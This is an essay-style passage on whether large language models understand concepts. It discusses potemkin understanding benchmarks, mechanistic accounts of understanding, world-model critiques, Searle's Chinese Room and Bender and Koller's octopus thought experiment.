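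Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, which classifies every example correctly. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that nobody with a mistaken interpretation in F_h would answer all correctly. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore have f*. But a language model might have an interpretation outside F_h that agrees with f* on all the keystone questions and differs elsewhere. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that human exams are valid tests of language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

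The conclusion is too strong, because an exam can still work when models make mistakes that people never make, as long as its questions detect those mistakes. Suppose a model treats a haiku as an eleven-line poem, a mistake that perhaps no person has ever made. It would still define a haiku incorrectly, so the exam would detect the mistake. The definitions in this study clearly missed many errors, however, and also requiring correct answers to several classification questions improved the exam only modestly.

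A more serious objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people for comparison. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such errors. But students often recite a definition and then misapply it. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Nobody concludes from this error that they don't understand who Noah was.

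Under the formal definition of potemkin understanding, a single wrong answer, even a slip, is enough to rule out understanding, so a poet who once miscounted a syllable would not understand haikus. If we excuse a person's occasional slips, we should excuse a model's too, and look for errors that recur when the model has time to check its work. Rhyming is also harder for a model that receives text tokens instead of sounds. Even so, the high error rates show that these models' ability to define a concept correctly is poor evidence that they can use it.

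To test whether the models were at least consistent, the researchers asked each one to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge it. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. Two newer models that reason in writing before they answer were much more consistent, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03.

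In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grade differed from the expected grade in about a third of cases, which is reported as a rate of 0.66 because the rate is again doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But the error could be a slip rather than a misunderstanding. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates shouldn't be applied to later models without repeating the tests.

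### Three varieties of understanding and their mechanisms

Behavioural tests like these leave open what inside a model produces the right and wrong answers. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three varieties of understanding, each tied to a kind of organization that researchers can look for inside a language model:

| Variety | What the model connects | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing or property | A feature, stored as a direction in the model's activations |
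| State-of-the-world | Facts about how things are, updated as they change | Learned links between features |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact circuit that replaces memorized facts |

Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. The feature therefore carried information about the model's input and also affected its output.

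State-of-the-world understanding would include a link between the features for Michael Jordan and for basketball players. The clearest case of principled understanding is grokking, in which a network that has memorized sums comes to rely on a general method of addition.

This scheme makes claims about understanding easier to test, since a researcher can look for each mechanism and may not find it. But a mechanism doesn't guarantee everything we might expect from the corresponding kind of understanding. The modular addition network connects thousands of sums by a single principle, yet it can't explain why the principle works or use it for anything else.

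Beckmann and Queloz also emphasize that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with memorized text and crude shortcuts in the same model. This could explain some of the potemkin results, because a model might use one mechanism to define a haiku and another to judge poems. Only an intervention can show which mechanism produced a particular answer.

### Is a world model enough?

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a system could keep an accurate record of objects, their states and the rules by which they change, and still lack understanding. They object to inferring from such a world model that a system understands the world as people do, but they don't deny that AI systems can understand things.

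One of their examples, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether a number is prime, someone places that many dominoes in an input row and pushes the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a particular line of dominoes falls. With 641 dominoes, that line stays standing. The better explanation for this is that 641 is prime, although an observer who tracks every domino can also say that the line stayed up because none of its neighbours fell.

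The observer has a complete description at the implementation level but lacks the normative interpretation, under which the machine tests whether numbers are prime. One could reply that a richer world model would include the fact that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi accept that this would deal with the example, but object that if any abstract fact can count as a state, the framework explains less and becomes hard to refute. That objection to the general framework is fair, but a particular claim that a network represents 641 as prime can still be tested, because changing that state should change the network's answers to other questions about the number's factors.

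Gupta and Pruthi's example from mathematics concerns understanding why a proof proceeds as it does. Every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 641 = 25² + 4². Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof of this in 1990, and many mathematicians can check each step without seeing why anyone would have thought of it. Henri Poincaré had already observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order and not another. Gupta and Pruthi borrow from Jeremy Avigad a list of abilities that show such understanding, including identifying the key step, explaining why a construction was natural and outlining the overall strategy. A tester can ask a system to demonstrate these abilities as well as produce a correct proof.

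In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump to a lower one. Someone could picture this perfectly without knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. According to Karl Popper, that person doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

This standard suits a claim to understand physics as a subject, but it seems too strict for a claim to understand how Bohr's atom works. A language model can also easily meet it superficially, because textbooks describe the problem Bohr faced. A better test would be to ask the system which parts of the theory would lose their justification if atoms emitted light at every frequency.

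### The Chinese Room

Some philosophers deny that any such test could establish understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. By following rules about the shapes of the characters, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that he still wouldn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program would have nothing that he didn't have, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

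The systems reply is that Searle looks for understanding in the wrong thing. He plays the part of a computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. If anything understands it, the whole system does, including the rulebook and his notes. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

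The man in Searle's argument doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't follow that no system inside him does. Someone who carries out a chess program by hand, without knowing what the numbers stand for, may produce brilliant moves without understanding chess. We can still ask what the program itself can do. The systems reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't show that the whole system understands Chinese.

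The dispute is also about which level of description matters for understanding. Defenders of the systems reply usually hold that the right organization is enough, whatever implements it. Searle held that the implementation matters. He argued that a program consists only of formal steps, which never determine what the symbols mean, and that brains understand because of their particular causal powers.

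The device that could compute either AND or OR supports Searle's point about formal steps, because it shows that even a complete account of how a system turns inputs into outputs can leave open what its states stand for. On Shea's and Millikan's theories, what they stand for depends on the system's history and its relations to its surroundings, so we don't have to appeal to the biology of the brain. Searle considered a version of the room inside a robot with cameras and replied that the man would only receive more symbols. But this reply is again about whether the man understands, while the claim is that the robot does.

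Whether the room would be conscious is a different question. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) argue in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that the answer depends on which level of description matters for consciousness.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller use a thought experiment about an octopus to examine what a system could learn from text alone. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

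The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus can reply that it's a great idea, but doesn't know what a coconut is. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

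Like Shanahan's argument about beliefs, this argument counts mainly against the bare network, and only if that network has received only text. It leaves open whether systems that also learn from images or act through software understand anything.

Other critics argue that text alone contains more than the example suggests. Anders Søgaard argues that the relations between words in a language model resemble the relations between the things they describe closely enough to help match the words to the things. Suppose A and B often mention how far apart places on A's island are. With enough of these distances, the octopus could draw a map that is correct except that it might be rotated or mirrored. If it then learned the true locations of three places that aren't in a straight line, it could locate the rest.

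In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried something similar with GPT-3, which had learned from text. They gave it a few examples that connected words such as "left" with positions in a small grid, then tested it on direction words that weren't in the examples. The largest version could generalize to some of the new words. But the grid was written in text, so a defender of the octopus argument could say that GPT-3 had only connected some symbols with others.

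Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words might refer to things because of where the words come from. People can use the name "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle because they picked it up from others, in a chain of use that goes back to him. A language model's words also come from such chains. This may explain how the octopus could refer to bears, but a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still ask whether the tree in the garden is an elm.

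The octopus in the bear example also has two problems: it has had no contact with bears, and it has read very little about them, because A and B had never discussed an attack. If they had discussed bears and sticks at length, the octopus might have given excellent advice. Bender and Koller could still say that A, not the octopus, supplies the meaning of that advice. But then the octopus's failure to help isn't evidence for their view, and the disagreement is about whether understanding a sentence requires contact with what it describes. We could require such contact before saying that a system knows what a coconut looks like, but not before saying that it can draw the right inferences from a sentence about coconuts.
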